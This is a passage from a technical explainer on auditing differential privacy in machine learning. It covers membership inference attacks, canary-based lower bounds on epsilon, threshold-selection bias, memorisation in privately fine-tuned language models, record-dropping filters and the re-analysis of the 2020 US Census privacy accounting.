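The attacks in this dispute were weak, so their low success rates are poor evidence that the models were private. On CIFAR-100, they barely succeeded even against the logistic regression model trained without differential privacy. The attack based on average error correctly identified 5,179 of that model's training records, but only 56% of the records it labelled as members were in the training set, compared with 50% for blind guessing. Adding noise to that model could not reduce the attack's success by much.

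The neural network was far more vulnerable to the attack because it had memorised its training data. It classified all of its training images correctly but only 17% of new ones. When it was trained without differential privacy, the attack identified 73% of its training images as members at a 5% false positive rate.

The attack was much less successful even with the weakest noise that Jayaraman and Evans tested on this network, where the Rényi upper bound on ε was 1,000. In one run, it identified 6,150 of the 10,000 members and wrongly labelled 2,126 non-members as members. Those rates imply an ε of at least 1.06 before correction for chance, about a thousandth of the upper bound.

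The attack is weak partly because it applies the same threshold to every record. A photograph that any model would classify easily looks like a member whether or not it was in the training data. In two training runs of the CIFAR-100 logistic regression, again at a Rényi bound of 1,000, the attack labelled 8,673 records as members both times, but only 55% of them were.

This also affects the counts of exposed members in the first table. According to Erlingsson and colleagues, those are members that the attack identified consistently across five runs. Random guessing at a 5% false positive rate would pick out about 500 members in each run but almost none in all five. An attack that always flags easy records can therefore produce a high count without revealing much about membership.

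Jayaraman and colleagues designed a stronger attack the following year. It makes many small random changes to a record and checks how often the model's error goes up. If the error nearly always goes up, the record sits near a low point of the error, which suggests that the model trained on it. Combining this test with the error on the record itself worked better than the earlier attacks. The combined attack succeeded against some models with differential privacy, but only at values of ε too high to guarantee much.

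How often an attack's "in" guesses are right also depends on the share of candidates who were members. In the neural network run above, half the candidates were members, and 74% of the "in" guesses were right. If only one candidate in ten had been a member, the same error rates would have made just 24% of them right. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that when at most 10% of candidates were members, even a much stronger attack's "in" guesses were often too unreliable to support a confident claim about any one person.

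For the reply's models with a noise multiplier of 1.06, the central-limit formula gives a true positive rate of about 50% at a 5% false positive rate, assuming the attacker sees every training step and the data are the worst case for privacy. The actual attack reached 7.8%. A better attack might have closed part of the gap, but some of it may be real protection, because the attacker saw only the final model and the data were ordinary shopping records.

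## Audits that measure leakage from below

An audit directly tests how much training could reveal about an unusual record by planting one that should be easy to detect, called a *canary*. Attacks on ordinary shopping records don't measure this.

### The steps of an audit

*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) describes the general procedure:

1. Choose a dataset and a canary, such as a blank image or a photograph with the wrong label.
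2. Train many models, tossing a coin each time to decide whether to include the canary.
3. Give each model a score. A common choice is the model's error on the canary, which tends to be lower if the model trained on it.
4. Guess "in" or "out" for each model by comparing its score with a threshold, and count the wrong guesses.
5. Replace the observed error rates with confidence limits, because a small number of models may have been lucky or unlucky.
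6. Convert the limits to a lower bound on ε.

The last step uses the definition of differential privacy in both directions. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) gives the formula as

ε ≥ max{0, ln((TPR_L − δ)/FPR_U), ln((TNR_L − δ)/FNR_U)}.

TNR and FNR are the true and false negative rates, and L and U mark lower and upper confidence limits. Auditors usually compute these limits with the Clopper–Pearson method. Its upper limit for the false positive rate is the rate at which there would be only, say, a 2.5% chance of seeing as few false positives as the auditor saw. Allowing a 2.5% chance of error for each of the two rates gives a lower bound on ε with 95% confidence.

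Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Adversary Instantiation*, provide numbers for a conversion. They trained models on CIFAR-10 with ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵ and tested for one ordinary image. The attack had a true positive rate of 1.7% and a false positive rate of 0.2%, which at face value gives

ln((0.017 − 0.00001)/0.002) = 2.14.

But 0.2% of 1,000 models is only two false positives. The confidence limits are 0.72% for the false positive rate and 0.99% for the true positive rate, so the lower bound is

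ln((0.0099 − 0.00001)/0.0072) = 0.32.

(Nasr and colleagues report 0.31.) Most of the apparent leakage disappears once the auditor allows for chance.

The number of models also limits how high an audit's lower bound on epsilon can be. If an attack makes no mistakes on 1,000 models trained with the canary and 1,000 trained without it, the upper confidence limit for each error rate is still 0.37%, and the lower bound is 5.60. Reaching a lower bound of 8 by this conversion would take about 11,000 models of each kind, even with no mistakes.

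### Matching the bound with worst-case data

The attack that gave a lower bound of 0.31 was the weakest of six that Nasr and colleagues tried in 2021. They gave the attacker more power in stages to find out which of the privacy accountant's assumptions mattered.

Access to all the intermediate models helped the attacker only slightly when the canary was a fixed image or shopping record. On the shopping data with ε = 2, this attack gave a lower bound of 0.25, and redesigning the canary at every step raised the bound to 0.37. The next attacker planted a gradient directly instead of a record, which the standard analysis allows because it only requires the gradient to be clipped. This attack gave a lower bound of about 0.3 at ε = 1, with a wider gap at higher values of ε.

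Only the last attacker, who also chose the rest of the dataset, came close to the upper bound. Nasr and colleagues labelled random images with the untrained network's own predictions, so these images produced almost no gradient. They also set the learning rate to zero, which stopped the noise from moving the weights. The planted gradient was then the only signal, and the audit gave a lower bound of 3.6 against the upper bound of 4.

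A model trained this way is useless, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) notes that such datasets may not reflect real threats. But the accountant's bound has to cover these datasets, so the result of 3.6 experimentally supports the theoretical floor for DP-SGD.

Nasr and colleagues wrote that the era of "free privacy" from better analysis was over unless researchers made new assumptions.

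### Getting more from each trained model

Some of the gap on ordinary data came from the conversion to ε. In the hospital's 100-step run, the exact ε is 1.99, and the best attack has a true positive rate of 3.4% at a 1% false positive rate. Even if the auditor trained unlimited models, the formula above would give only ln(3.4), or 1.22, at those rates. To reach 1.99, the auditor would need a threshold with a false positive rate of about 0.001%, and would have to train a very large number of models to measure it.

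Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, use the trade-off curve instead. If the auditor knows that the noise is Gaussian, the two error rates determine the distance between the bell curves:

μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR_U) − Φ⁻¹(FNR_U).

For the hospital's run, a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 96.6% give μ = 0.5, which converts to the exact ε of 1.99.

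The difference is just as large with a realistic number of models. Suppose the hospital trains 1,000 models with Alice's record and 1,000 without it, and sets the threshold halfway between the two curves. It should expect about 401 errors in each group. The confidence limit on each error rate is 43.2%, which gives a lower bound of 0.27 by the general formula and 1.3 by the Gaussian one.

The larger figure depends on knowing the shape of the noise. A randomised response mechanism that returns the true answer 59.9% of the time has the same error rates but an exact ε of only 0.40. Modi and colleagues warn that extrapolating from a Gaussian curve can inflate a lower bound when the mechanism's real curve is not Gaussian.

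Nasr and colleagues' 2023 audit also needed far fewer training runs. They planted a gradient of the maximum length with only one nonzero coordinate. At each step, they formed one noisy sum with this gradient and one without it, and recorded that coordinate in both. Each step supplied two observations, so two training runs were enough.

The audit then bounded ε for a single step and used an accountant to extend the result to the complete run. It therefore tests the noise in each step but relies on theory to combine the privacy loss across steps. It could miss an error in how a program selects its batches.

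These are the lower bounds for a large image classifier trained on the ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs:

| Reported bound | General formula | Trade-off curve | Trade-off curve with a Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 1.37 | 3.40 | 3.73 |
| 8 | 3.63 | 5.80 | 7.09 |
| 16 | 5.25 | 11.14 | 13.95 |

The first two columns of lower bounds use Clopper–Pearson limits. The Bayesian interval starts from an assumed distribution of error rates and updates it with the observations, so its 95% level has a different meaning. Nasr and colleagues say it's unclear whether their approximation of this interval gives a statistically sound lower bound, so 5.80 is the safer figure to compare with 8.

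According to the 2023 paper, the earlier audit with planted gradients had found a lower bound of less than 1 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. The increase to 5.80 came from a better test and a better conversion. The choice of data made little difference. Also at ε = 8, Nasr and colleagues found 6.40 for shopping records and 7.14 for images made of random pixels. A planted gradient has the maximum length whatever the other records look like.

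### Auditing only the final model

Most attackers can't plant gradients or watch each training step. When Nasr and colleagues planted an image and looked only at finished models, they obtained a lower bound of about 1.6 from 2,000 training runs for the same classifier at ε = 8. They detected no leakage on the random images.

Annamalai and De Cristofaro narrowed this gap in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024) by choosing the starting weights. The accountant's bound holds for any starting weights, including those of a network already trained on similar data. Such a network makes small errors on ordinary records, so their gradients are short and the canary is easier to detect. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, five epochs of pretraining on separate images cut the average gradient length from 1.00 to 0.51 and raised the lower bound from 3.41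 to 6.48.

All the audits in this table are of small neural networks with a reported bound of 10, and the canary was a blank image:

| Starting weights | Training records | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 30,000 (MNIST) or 25,000 (CIFAR-10) | 3.41 | 0.69 |
| Pre-trained | 30,000 (MNIST) or 25,000 (CIFAR-10) | 6.48 | 4.96 |
| Pre-trained | 1,000 | 7.21 | 6.95 |

Each figure is an average over five audits of 200 models. With 100 models of each kind, the general formula can't return more than about 3.3, so all higher figures rely on the Gaussian conversion. At a reported bound of 1, the same audits gave only 0.08 for MNIST and 0.00 for CIFAR-10 with pre-trained weights and the larger datasets.

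Annamalai and De Cristofaro trained on all the records at every step. *The Last Iterate Advantage* noted that hiding the intermediate models never improves the worst-case ε in this setting, so an audit of the final model could in principle reach the full bound. Annamalai and De Cristofaro's results show how much of that bound an attacker can reach with a neural network and real images. The results don't cover small batches, where hiding the intermediate models might help more.

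Training from pre-trained weights and training from random weights are different mechanisms with the same reported bound. The difference between 0.69 and 4.96 on CIFAR-10 may therefore reflect a real difference in leakage, not just the weakness of the earlier test.

### Auditing in a single training run

Training hundreds of models is too expensive for most developers. In 2023, Thomas Steinke, Milad Nasr and Matthew Jagielski introduced an audit that needs only one model. The auditor prepares thousands of canaries, tosses a coin for each to decide whether to include it, trains the model and guesses which canaries were in the data. A theorem limits how many guesses can be right under a given ε and δ, even though the guesses all concern the same model and are not independent.

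That method turns each canary's score into a guess or discards it, so it loses information about how strong the evidence was. Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, keep the scores. They plant gradients as in Nasr and colleagues' 2023 audit. For each canary, they add up its signal in the noisy gradients over all T steps and divide by √T. If C is the clipping limit and s is the standard deviation of the noise, the score's distribution is approximately

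- without the canary: N(0, s²)
- with the canary: N(√T · qC, s² + q(1 − q)C²).

With Agrawal and colleagues' settings for ε = 8 (T = 2,500, q = 0.0819, C = 1 and s = 2.62), the second curve is centred at 50 × 0.0819 = 4.1, about 1.56 standard deviations from the centre of the first. They estimate the mean and spread of both groups from 5,000 canaries, find the range of ε values consistent with the data, and report the lowest.

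Agrawal and colleagues obtained a lower bound of 6.65 on ε, against the reported value of 8. On the same task, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski's method gave 3.33, and a refinement by Saeed Mahloujifar and colleagues gave 4.70. Across the values of ε they tested, Agrawal and colleagues recovered between 63% and 84% of the theoretical limit.

Much of the remaining gap is probably statistical, because the observed scores closely matched the predicted curves. The confidence level depends on the scores being Gaussian, and the tighter of the two methods for constructing the range has the stated coverage only for large samples. The estimated error from the Gaussian approximation is far smaller than δ for the settings used.

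An audit with planted gradients is a good check that a program adds the right amount of noise, but it measures little about leakage from real photographs. The auditor sets the canary's gradient to the maximum length and places it in a coordinate to which the other images contribute almost nothing. A developer who wants to know what the finished model reveals about its training images still needs to test images like them.

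Single-run audits remain much weaker. When an auditor plants many records, called canaries, in one model's training data, the canaries can interfere with each other and become harder to detect. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) reduces this problem by choosing canaries that affect each other less, but its single-run audits still give smaller lower bounds on privacy loss than audits with many models. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a lower bound of only 0.09 for Pythia-1b, a small language model, in one setting where it was trained with ε = 5.

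### Choosing the threshold afterwards

Many published lower bounds are higher than the evidence supports. After collecting the scores, auditors often try every threshold, compute a 95% lower bound for each and report the highest. Each bound has a small chance of exceeding the true ε, and reporting the highest makes an overestimate more likely.

Nasr and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that this was "technically not valid". They followed common practice anyway, arguing that every threshold gives the same result with Gaussian noise and enough observations. Annamalai and De Cristofaro used the same argument. But with limited observations, the results differ by chance, and the highest is usually too high.

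Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, measured the effect in simulations where they knew the true value. They drew scores from two bell curves two standard deviations apart and ran 10,000 audits with 10,000 scores in each group. The supposed 95% lower bound exceeded the true value in 19.4% of audits instead of at most 5%. Collecting more scores increased the error rate, which was 8.9% with 1,000 in each group.

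An auditor can avoid the bias in several ways:

- Fix the threshold before seeing any scores.
- Choose the threshold on one part of the scores and compute the lower bound on the rest. A version called K-fold repeats this with different parts and uses a stricter confidence level.
- Use a margin of error that covers all thresholds at once. The DKW inequality gives such a margin for independent scores. With 500 models in each group, it adds about six percentage points to each error rate.

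Dorseuil and colleagues then repeated earlier audits and computed the lower bounds both ways. They included a 2025 audit of final models by Tudor Cebere, Aurélien Bellet and Nicolas Papernot, who planted a gradient at every step while training a small network on housing data. The last column gives the highest average from the valid methods:

| Audit | Reported bound | Best threshold, uncorrected | Valid lower bound |
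|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues (2023), every step | 1 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| | 8 | 6.83 | 5.38 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro, final model, last layer only | 1 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| | 10 | 9.14 | 8.06 |
| Cebere, Bellet and Papernot, final model | 1 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| | 8 | 7.11 | 6.60 |

For Annamalai and De Cristofaro's audit, the correction lowers the result by 74% at ε = 1 and by 12% at ε = 10. These figures are for a network pretrained on a large public dataset, with only its last layer trained privately. Dorseuil and colleagues did not recompute the 7.21 and 6.95 for networks trained in full. Those audits chose thresholds in the same way and used fewer models, so valid lower bounds would probably be smaller for them too.

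Part of each reduction comes from excess caution. In the simulations, the valid methods' lower bounds exceeded the true value in fewer than 0.5% of audits, although a 95% method is allowed to do so in up to 5%, so a less cautious valid method could recover some of the difference. The choice among valid methods also affects the bound, and Dorseuil and colleagues advise auditors to make it before seeing the scores. For a 2020 audit that had already used separate models to choose its threshold, switching to K-fold raised the lower bound by 16% to 40%.

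The statistical problem matters most when an audit is used as proof. A regulator who treats a lower bound above the reported ε as a violation could wrongly accuse about one compliant developer in five. One of Annamalai and De Cristofaro's five audits of last-layer training gave a lower bound of 10.10, above the upper bound of 10, which they attributed to chance.

The corrections weaken the evidence about how close attacks on real models come to the theoretical floor. They don't affect the floor itself, which involves no estimated error rates.

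### What a gap can mean

A valid lower bound close to the reported upper bound leaves little room for later calculations to lower the upper bound for the same mechanism, observer, δ and neighbouring relation. In the last-layer audit, the corrected lower bound is 8.06 and the reported upper bound is 10, so a tighter analysis could reduce the reported figure by at most about a fifth, subject to the audit's confidence level. A privacy accountant that returned 3 for that training would almost certainly be wrong.

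A wide gap has more than one possible explanation. The reported bound may be loose, the attack may be weak, or the data may be benign, meaning that the records under test have little effect on the model. Suppose that an audit of a 100-step run like the hospital's finds that the scores with and without the canary form bell curves 0.05 standard deviations apart. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the highest lower bound that those scores can support is 0.16. Each of these runs would produce them:

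| Cause of the gap | What happened | Reported bound | Exact worst-case ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose bound | σ = 200, and the hospital used basic composition | 2.86 | 0.16 |
| Weak attack | σ = 20, and the auditor looked at only one of the 100 steps | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| Benign data | σ = 20, and the canary's gradient had length 0.1 at every step | 1.99 | 1.99 |

The scores alone can't distinguish these cases. If basic composition is the cause, a better accountant will lower the reported 2.86 to 0.16. If the auditor ignored 99 steps, including them will raise the lower bound to 1.99. If the canary had short gradients, no attack on it can show more than 0.16, though another record in the same data may be far more exposed.

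In practice, the auditor would struggle to measure even 0.16. With fewer than about 10,000 models of each kind, two curves so close together would usually give no positive lower bound.

An auditor can narrow down the cause of the gap between the audit's lower bound and the reported upper bound by changing one condition at a time, as Nasr and colleagues did in 2021. If a stronger canary raises the lower bound, the earlier canary caused at least part of the gap. If nothing raises it, the auditor may have reached the true limit or may have failed to find a stronger attack. Showing that the reported upper bound is loose requires proving a smaller one.

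Past audits give reason to be careful with a low result. In 2021, Nasr and colleagues thought stronger attacks were unlikely to fully close the gap between measured leakage and the upper bound for realistic attackers. In 2024, Annamalai and De Cristofaro closed much of that gap for some models by choosing the starting weights, although their audits with random weights still found an epsilon of only 0.69 on CIFAR-10. Nobody has shown whether that 0.69 reflects real protection or a canary that was too hard to detect.

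The same uncertainty applies to the language model with a lower bound of 0.09 and a reported upper bound of 5. Its developer can't publish 0.09 as the model's ε, because only the upper bound covers every possible attack, including any stronger than the audit's.

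## Training changes that alter leakage while the bound stays the same

A developer can change how much a model leaks without changing its reported ε. Many combinations of sampling rate, noise and number of steps give the same ε, and the standard calculation doesn't include the learning rate, which also affects the trained model.

### Language models trained to the same ε

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Privacy Variance*, fine-tuned language models with the same ε but different training settings and found that some models memorised far more than others. They fine-tuned two sizes of GPT-2 on 33,508 Enron emails, and Llama-2 models on questions and answers about 180 invented authors. For each combination of batch size, number of steps and learning rate, they used Gopi and colleagues' numerical accountant to set the noise for a target ε between 1 and 16.

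A model that has learned nothing from its training data leaks nothing about it, so the comparison included only models that achieved at least 90% of the best model's improvement over the pre-trained model on new text.

They then measured how well each model had memorised certain secrets, such as phone numbers in email signatures or the genre an invented author writes in. They used three scores:

- The adversarial compression ratio is the length of a secret divided by the length of the shortest prompt they could find that makes the model produce it. A score of 2 means that a prompt half as long as the secret is enough.
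- The verbatim memorisation ratio is how often the model completes a secret correctly when given its beginning.
- The attribute inference ratio is the share of authors whose genre appears in at least one of ten answers to a question about what they write.

At ε = 8, one configuration of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model revealed more than 80% of the authors' genres, while another revealed very few. The pre-trained model, which had never seen the authors, scored 13.5%. Models trained without differential privacy scored 100% because Hu and colleagues tested only the 52 authors whose genres three such models had all reproduced, so the 80% figure covers only the secrets that are easiest to memorise.

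Random variation between training runs explains only part of the spread in compression ratio across configurations. For the smaller GPT-2 model at ε = 8, the ratio's standard deviation was 0.41 across configurations and 0.19 across repeated runs of the same configuration. At ε = 1 both figures were 0.06, so for that model the choice of settings affected the ratio mainly when the guarantee was loose.

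### Which settings increased memorisation

Hu and colleagues fitted a regression to the scores at a fixed ε. Larger batches, more steps and higher learning rates were all associated with more memorisation. For the smaller GPT-2 model at ε = 4, the coefficients on the logarithms of these settings were 0.13, 0.37 and 0.51, respectively. Doubling the learning rate therefore raised the predicted score about four times as much as doubling the batch size. The coefficients ranked in the same order for Llama-2.

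Memorisation increased with the number of steps, even though the longer runs added more noise at each step. In one calculation, for 180,000 records, batches of 4,096 and ε = 4, going from 150 steps to 2,000 raises the required noise multiplier σ from 0.80 to 1.43. A higher noise multiplier therefore does not guarantee lower leakage when other settings change with it.

Guides to private training recommend large batches, many steps and high learning rates because these improve accuracy at a given ε. Hu and colleagues conclude that some of this improvement comes with more memorisation, which can't be seen by comparing only accuracy and ε.

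However, models of similar quality could differ widely in how much they memorised, so the trade-off is not strict. Hu and colleagues used the regression to write rules for choosing among such models. For example, of two runs that process the same total number of records at the same learning rate, the rules favour the one with larger batches and fewer steps. In almost all their tests, models chosen this way had memorised less than models chosen for quality alone.

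### Why one ε allows different amounts of leakage

For a single noisy count, ε and δ determine the noise, which determines how well any attack can do. DP-SGD has no such one-to-one relation between the privacy parameters and attack performance, and Hu and colleagues suggest two possible reasons.

One is that standard accounting covers an observer of every step, while their tests used only the final model. The hospital's training with a penalty on large weights shows how much this can matter. With all records in every batch, the best attack on the full sequence of models depends only on √T/σ. The four runs below therefore all have a reported ε of 1.99, and an observer of every step can reach a true positive rate (TPR) of 3.4% at a 1% false positive rate. An observer of the final model does worse, by an amount that depends on the settings:

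| Steps | σ | Shrinkage of the weights per step | Reported ε | Best attack's TPR on the final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 10% | 1.99 | 2.7% |
| 100 | 20 | 10% | 1.99 | 1.7% |
| 400 | 40 | 10% | 1.99 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 20 | 5% | 1.99 | 2.2% |

The last run has half the learning rate of the others. This halves the effect of the penalty, so traces of Alice's early gradients last longer.

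In this example, more steps and a higher learning rate reduce leakage, whereas in Hu and colleagues' experiments they were associated with more memorisation. The direction of the effect depends on the model and the data, and cannot be predicted from ε.

The other possible reason is that two runs can have the same ε at one δ and different ε at every other δ. Hu and colleagues simulated runs of 150, 500 and 2,000 steps with the same sampling rate, each with enough noise to give ε = 4 at δ = 10⁻⁶. The longest run has the highest ε at larger values of δ and the lowest at smaller values, so none of the three is more private than the others at every δ.

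Training changes can alter leakage at a fixed bound even when the attacker sees every step. In *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023) studied an attacker who sees all the noisy gradients, knows every record except one, and must pick the missing record from a list of candidates. They proved a limit on the attacker's success and built an attack that nearly reaches it. At the same ε and δ, success rates differed significantly between settings and were lower when the sampling rate was lower.

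Reporting the full trade-off curve, as Gomez and colleagues recommend, would show such differences. But it wouldn't show the effect of the learning rate, because the standard curve doesn't depend on the learning rate either.

Models with the same ε can leak different amounts, which is a problem for regulators. A regulator might test one model with ε = 8, find little memorisation and approve every model with an ε of 8 or less. Another developer could meet that standard with different settings and release a model that reveals most of the secrets it was tested for. Hu and colleagues therefore argue that ε alone can't certify a model as safe.

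### What the memorisation scores leave out

Differential privacy's ε bounds how much the output can depend on one record, but the scores measure leakage of secrets that each occur in several records. The most common Enron secret, a signature with two phone numbers, is in 925 emails, and the rarest is in 24. At ε = 8, removing one email could change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e⁸, so removing all 24 could change it by a factor of up to e¹⁹², which is too large to be a useful limit. The 80% result comes from a version of the author data that includes paraphrases, in which each genre appears in about 15 records on average.

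A high score is therefore compatible with ε = 8, and a difference between two scores does not show that the exact ε for a single record differs. Hu and colleagues say that the number of records per secret is less important because they focus on variation. That is fair when comparing configurations, but the number still matters when judging whether ε = 8 protects a patient.

Hu and colleagues also audited some of the GPT-2 models with planted canaries. The lower bounds on ε varied between configurations but had almost no relation to memorisation, with a rank correlation of −0.13 at ε = 8. Raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.003 increased the memorisation scores but reduced the audit's lower bound. The lower bound instead tended to be higher for better models. The researchers leave open whether the audit was too weak to detect the real differences or whether memorising a repeated secret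 differs from revealing a single record.

They also shuffled the data into batches but calculated ε as if the batches had been sampled independently. They consider this unimportant because they treated all models alike. But the resulting error in ε can depend on the settings, so the models' guarantees may not have been exactly equal.

The experiments still show that models with the same reported ε can differ greatly in what a user can extract from them.

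### Dropping records during training

Training can also change in ways that lower leakage at the same ε. Modi and colleagues do this by dropping unusual records as training proceeds:

1. Train with DP-SGD for one epoch, and give each record a score whenever it appears in a batch. In most of their experiments, the score is the size of the largest coordinate of the record's gradient.
2. At the end of the epoch, select the records with the highest scores, for example five from each class.
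3. Replace the gradients of those records with zero for the rest of the run.
4. Repeat after every epoch.

Over 100 epochs, this removed 5,000 images, which is 8.3% of MNIST and 10% of CIFAR-10.

The guarantee provably holds even when adding Alice's record changes which other records the filter drops, because the remaining datasets never differ by more than one record. Suppose that four other patients have scores of 9, 7, 5 and 3, and the filter drops the two highest. Without Alice, the patients with 5 and 3 remain. If Alice is in the data with a score of 8, the filter drops 9 and 8, and the patients with 7, 5 and 3 remain. The two remaining datasets differ only by the record of the patient with a score of 7.

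The privacy bound for the next step covers every pair of neighbouring datasets, so the losses add up as they do in ordinary DP-SGD and the accountant returns the same ε.

The proof requires that each score depend only on the record and the noisy model. If the scores used the average gradient of all patients, Alice's record could change everyone's score, and the filter might drop different people depending on whether she was included. The number of records to drop must also be fixed in advance. Removing the patients with the highest personal ε doesn't automatically meet these conditions, so it could break the guarantee. The hospital also has to keep the list of dropped records secret, because the noise protects only the models.

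### Audits with and without the filter

Modi and colleagues audited final models with a reported ε of 10, usually training 200 with a canary and 200 without. For the blank image in the table, they trained 500 of each:

| Canary | Data | Lower bound without the filter | Lower bound with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank image | MNIST | 4.01 | 0.09 |
| Image unlike the usual variation in the data | MNIST | 3.46 | 0 |
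| | CIFAR-10 | 2.93 | 0 |
| Image altered to fool the model | MNIST | 3.03 | 0 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| Image with a wrong label | MNIST | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 0.47 | 0 |

These figures rely on a Gaussian conversion and on choosing the best threshold afterwards, both of which can inflate a lower bound. Modi and colleagues also report stricter results that avoid both, with half the models set aside for choosing the threshold. In these results, the lower bound for the blank image falls from 0.89 without the filter to 0 with it. For the second canary on MNIST, the bound is 0 with or without the filter, so the stricter results don't confirm that the filter helped.

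In three other comparisons, the audit result was higher with the filter. Modi and colleagues think chance may explain these results, which is plausible given the number of models. Two audits of a blank image on CIFAR-10, both with filtering after every epoch, gave 0 and 0.43.

The filter usually reduced accuracy only slightly. On MNIST at ε = 10, accuracy on new images fell from 98.6% to 97.9%. The largest drop, also at ε = 10, was on the shopping records, from 87.7% to 83.1%.

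The filter mainly disadvantages unusual people. In a version of MNIST where colour divided each class into a majority and a minority, the filter removed every minority image when the minority was 0.5% of the class, and 3% to 4% of minority images when it was 25%. In both cases, it removed about 1% of the majority. If Alice has a rare condition, a filter like this may protect her by stopping the model from learning about patients like her.

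### Attacks designed to defeat the filter

The filter can also increase leakage. Modi and colleagues showed this by planting gradients directly, which gives the attacker more power than planting images. They used 500 gradients of size 1 in one direction and 600 of size 5/6 in the opposite direction. These gradients sum to zero, so ordinary training reveals little about them. The filter removes the larger gradients first, and the remaining 600 then push the model strongly in one direction.

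The audit's lower bound rose from 4.43 without the filter to 27.26 with it. The 27.26 doesn't contradict the reported ε of 10, because it applies to the whole group of planted records rather than to one. It comes from the Gaussian conversion, but the bound also rises under the stricter method, from 0.87 to 3.49.

In another attack, they planted 500 copies of a gradient just small enough to escape removal. The lower bound for the group was 27.26 with or without the filter.

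They could not reproduce the cancelling attack with ordinary inputs because they could not control the size of each record's gradient throughout training. An attacker who can only contribute records would face the same difficulty, at least with the same methods.

### A possible blind spot in the audits

A lower bound near zero may mean that the filtered model leaks little, or that the audit tested the wrong records. Researchers designed these canaries to stand out in ordinary DP-SGD, but the filter removes records that stand out, and it removes these early in training. A less conspicuous record might stay in for all 100 epochs and be easier to detect in the trained model, but the audit would not test for it.

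Modi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and tried to design a canary that escapes the filter. Their best attempts delayed removal from about epoch 6 to epoch 17 on average, but the filtered models still gave a lower bound of 0. However, the search was limited because optimising for detectability after training was too hard to compute, so it favoured images that fit their wrong label before training.

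They also checked whether other training images became exposed and found much weaker signals than the canary produced without the filter. As they describe the test, all the models started from the same ordinary images and only the canary varied. The test could therefore show whether the canary affected the model's errors on other images, but not whether an attacker could tell that those images were in the training data.

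For an observer who sees every step, the filter does not lower the exact worst-case ε. For example, a dataset could contain Alice's record and thousands of decoys, each decoy with its whole gradient in one coordinate. Alice's gradient has the same length but is spread over two coordinates, so her score is always lower. The filter removes only decoys, and her record stays in to the end. The attacker knows the decoys and subtracts them, which leaves the same two distributions as in ordinary DP-SGD. Any reduction in leakage from the filter is therefore limited to particular data and cannot give a smaller ε for all datasets.

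### Changes to the bound and changes to leakage

The reported ε and leakage respond to different things. The table assumes standard accounting for an observer of every step and a fixed δ:

| Change | Reported ε | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Better accountant, same training run | Falls | Stays the same |
| Less noise, other settings fixed | Rises | Usually rises |
| More steps, with noise added to keep ε fixed | Stays the same | More memorisation in the language models, less leakage in the hospital example |
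| Higher learning rate | Stays the same | More memorisation in the language models, less leakage in the hospital example |
| Dropping high-scoring records | Stays the same | Lower for most planted images, higher in the cancelling attack |
| Publishing the intermediate models | Stays the same | Can rise |

A hospital that wants to protect its patients better can add noise, keep its intermediate models secret, or choose the training setting that leaks least in tests from several with similar accuracy. If it tests models trained on its patients' records, the comparison uses private data, and the ε of the chosen run does not cover that use. Hu and colleagues did not account for this use in their figures, as is common in the field.

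## Released systems whose bounds were later revised

Researchers have recalculated ε for systems that are already public. The new ε for the 2020 US Census tables is lower because the published bound was correct but loose. Many models trained with DP-SGD need a higher ε than the published one, which was calculated for a slightly different training procedure than the one used.

### The 2020 Census tables

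The Census tables are noisy counts rather than a trained model, but their privacy accounting uses the same Gaussian mathematics. The re-analysis concerns the Demographic and Housing Characteristics File, which breaks the population down by characteristics such as age, sex, race and household type. (The ε of 19.61 that Terada and colleagues examined is for the redistricting tables, a separate product of the same census.) The file uses ten queries at each of eight geographic levels, from the census block to the whole country, so each person's record affects 80 counts.

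The US Census Bureau set a total zCDP budget of ρ = 4.9622, gave each count a share ρᵢ of it, and added whole-number Gaussian noise with variance 1/ρᵢ. *A Sieve-Accelerated Quadrature Method for Exact Privacy Accounting* (Su, Su and Wang, 2026) reproduces one allocation in which a block-level count has ρᵢ = 0.0011, so its noise has a standard deviation of about 30. Most state-level counts have ρᵢ = 0.0999 and noise with a standard deviation of about 3.

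The Bureau's neighbouring datasets differ by one swapped record. Replacing a resident of Philadelphia with a resident of Cambridge can change 80 counts in each place. Each count costs ρᵢ/2, and the 160 costs add up to ρ. The simple zCDP conversion then gives, at δ = 10⁻¹⁰,

ε = 4.9622 + 2√(4.9622 × 23.03) = 26.34.

The Bureau knew that this conversion was loose. Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022), who built the system for the Bureau, say in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* that they deliberately avoided the tightest conversion. The looser one lets readers interpret δ as an upper bound on the probability that the stated ε fails to hold.

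It was an open question whether the same noise satisfied a stronger guarantee. Su, Su and Wang trace the question to *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022). In *The 2020 United States Decennial Census Is More Private* (2024), they combined the trade-off curves of the individual counts to show that the noise did satisfy one. The first version of their paper reported that between 8.50% and 13.76% of the privacy budget was unused at each of the eight levels.

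That analysis simplified the problem by defining neighbours as datasets that differ by one added or removed record and by assuming equally large noise in every count. The 2026 paper drops both simplifications. The file uses 43 allocations of the budget, so there are 946 pairs to check. The earlier method needed about 1,000 processor hours for one pair, while the new method needs half an hour.

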